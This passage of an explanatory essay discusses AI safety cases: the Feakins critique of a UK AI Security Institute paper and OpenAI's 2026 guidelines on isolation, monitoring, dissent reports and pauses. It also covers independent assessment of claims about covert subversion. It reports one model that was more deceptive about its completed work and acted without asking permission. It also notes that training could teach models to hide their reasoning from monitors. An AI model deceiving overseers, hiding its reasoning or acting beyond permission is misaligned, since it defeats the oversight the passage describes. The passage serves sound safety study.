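*Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025), by Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, addresses the issue more directly. According to Feakins and colleagues, the paper covers steps developers can take during development and how far current training encourages deception, and it proposes separate components such as a "pretraining safety case". They object that this division hides how decisions at one stage affect the next. They also read the paper as treating arguments from an organisation's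 culture as relevant only to less capable systems, and argue that such arguments matter more as capability grows.

The two sides disagree less than the criticism suggests. Writing a separate case for each stage has a practical advantage, because a developer must decide whether to start training long before there is a model to test. The bigger problem is that a decision made in development reveals little about how the model will behave. A developer who filters the training data has to test the model to find out what it can no longer do, whereas an engineer can calculate how much stronger a turbine blade will be if it is made thicker.

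Evidence from development therefore can't replace tests of learned behaviour, but Feakins and colleagues are right that it affects how much weight the test results deserve. It did so with the blackmail scores.

Some critics would prefer that developers not use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that writing them has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

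### OpenAI's guidelines and reviews

In September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The guidelines do not cover deployment inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They ask for arguments about how the developer trains, contains and monitors the model. For example, developers should fix training tasks that reward cheating, and automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because training might then teach the model to hide its reasoning.

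Several of OpenAI's training rules prepare for the possibility that a safety case is wrong. According to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), another member of the team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the case, and the training team has to answer it. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause every affected run. IT之家 adds that developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for instance to generate data or to grade other models. A false claim about one model may therefore undermine the cases for several others.

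OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines also have a heading for the completeness of the remaining risks. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomes the list but worries about relying on enumeration, and doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

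OpenAI's November post divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. Between stages, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review. During research, the company relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it is less sure of the model's alignment. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out of the isolated environment. Once employees or customers use a model, it has more access, and safety depends more on its alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Evidence that the isolation works is of little use after the model has left it, so each review needs a largely new argument.

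According to thezvi, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because safety testing showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The company hoped to train later models from the same base.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has published a full safety case for any model or training run. The September guidelines give internal oversight bodies access to the cases and require public disclosure of investigators' findings after serious incidents. Anthropic's risk reports present an argument to the public, though in prose.

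Outsiders may soon report on parts of OpenAI's argument. In November, the company signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will assess these four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
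- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about training is the kind of development evidence Feakins and colleagues want. Apollo plans to publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

OpenAI's leaders have also proposed a common trigger for new safety arguments, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The main measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. This trigger needs no list of hazards, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity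 figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also would not change when the refund agent gained the power to change delivery addresses, because the shop added that tool without changing the model.
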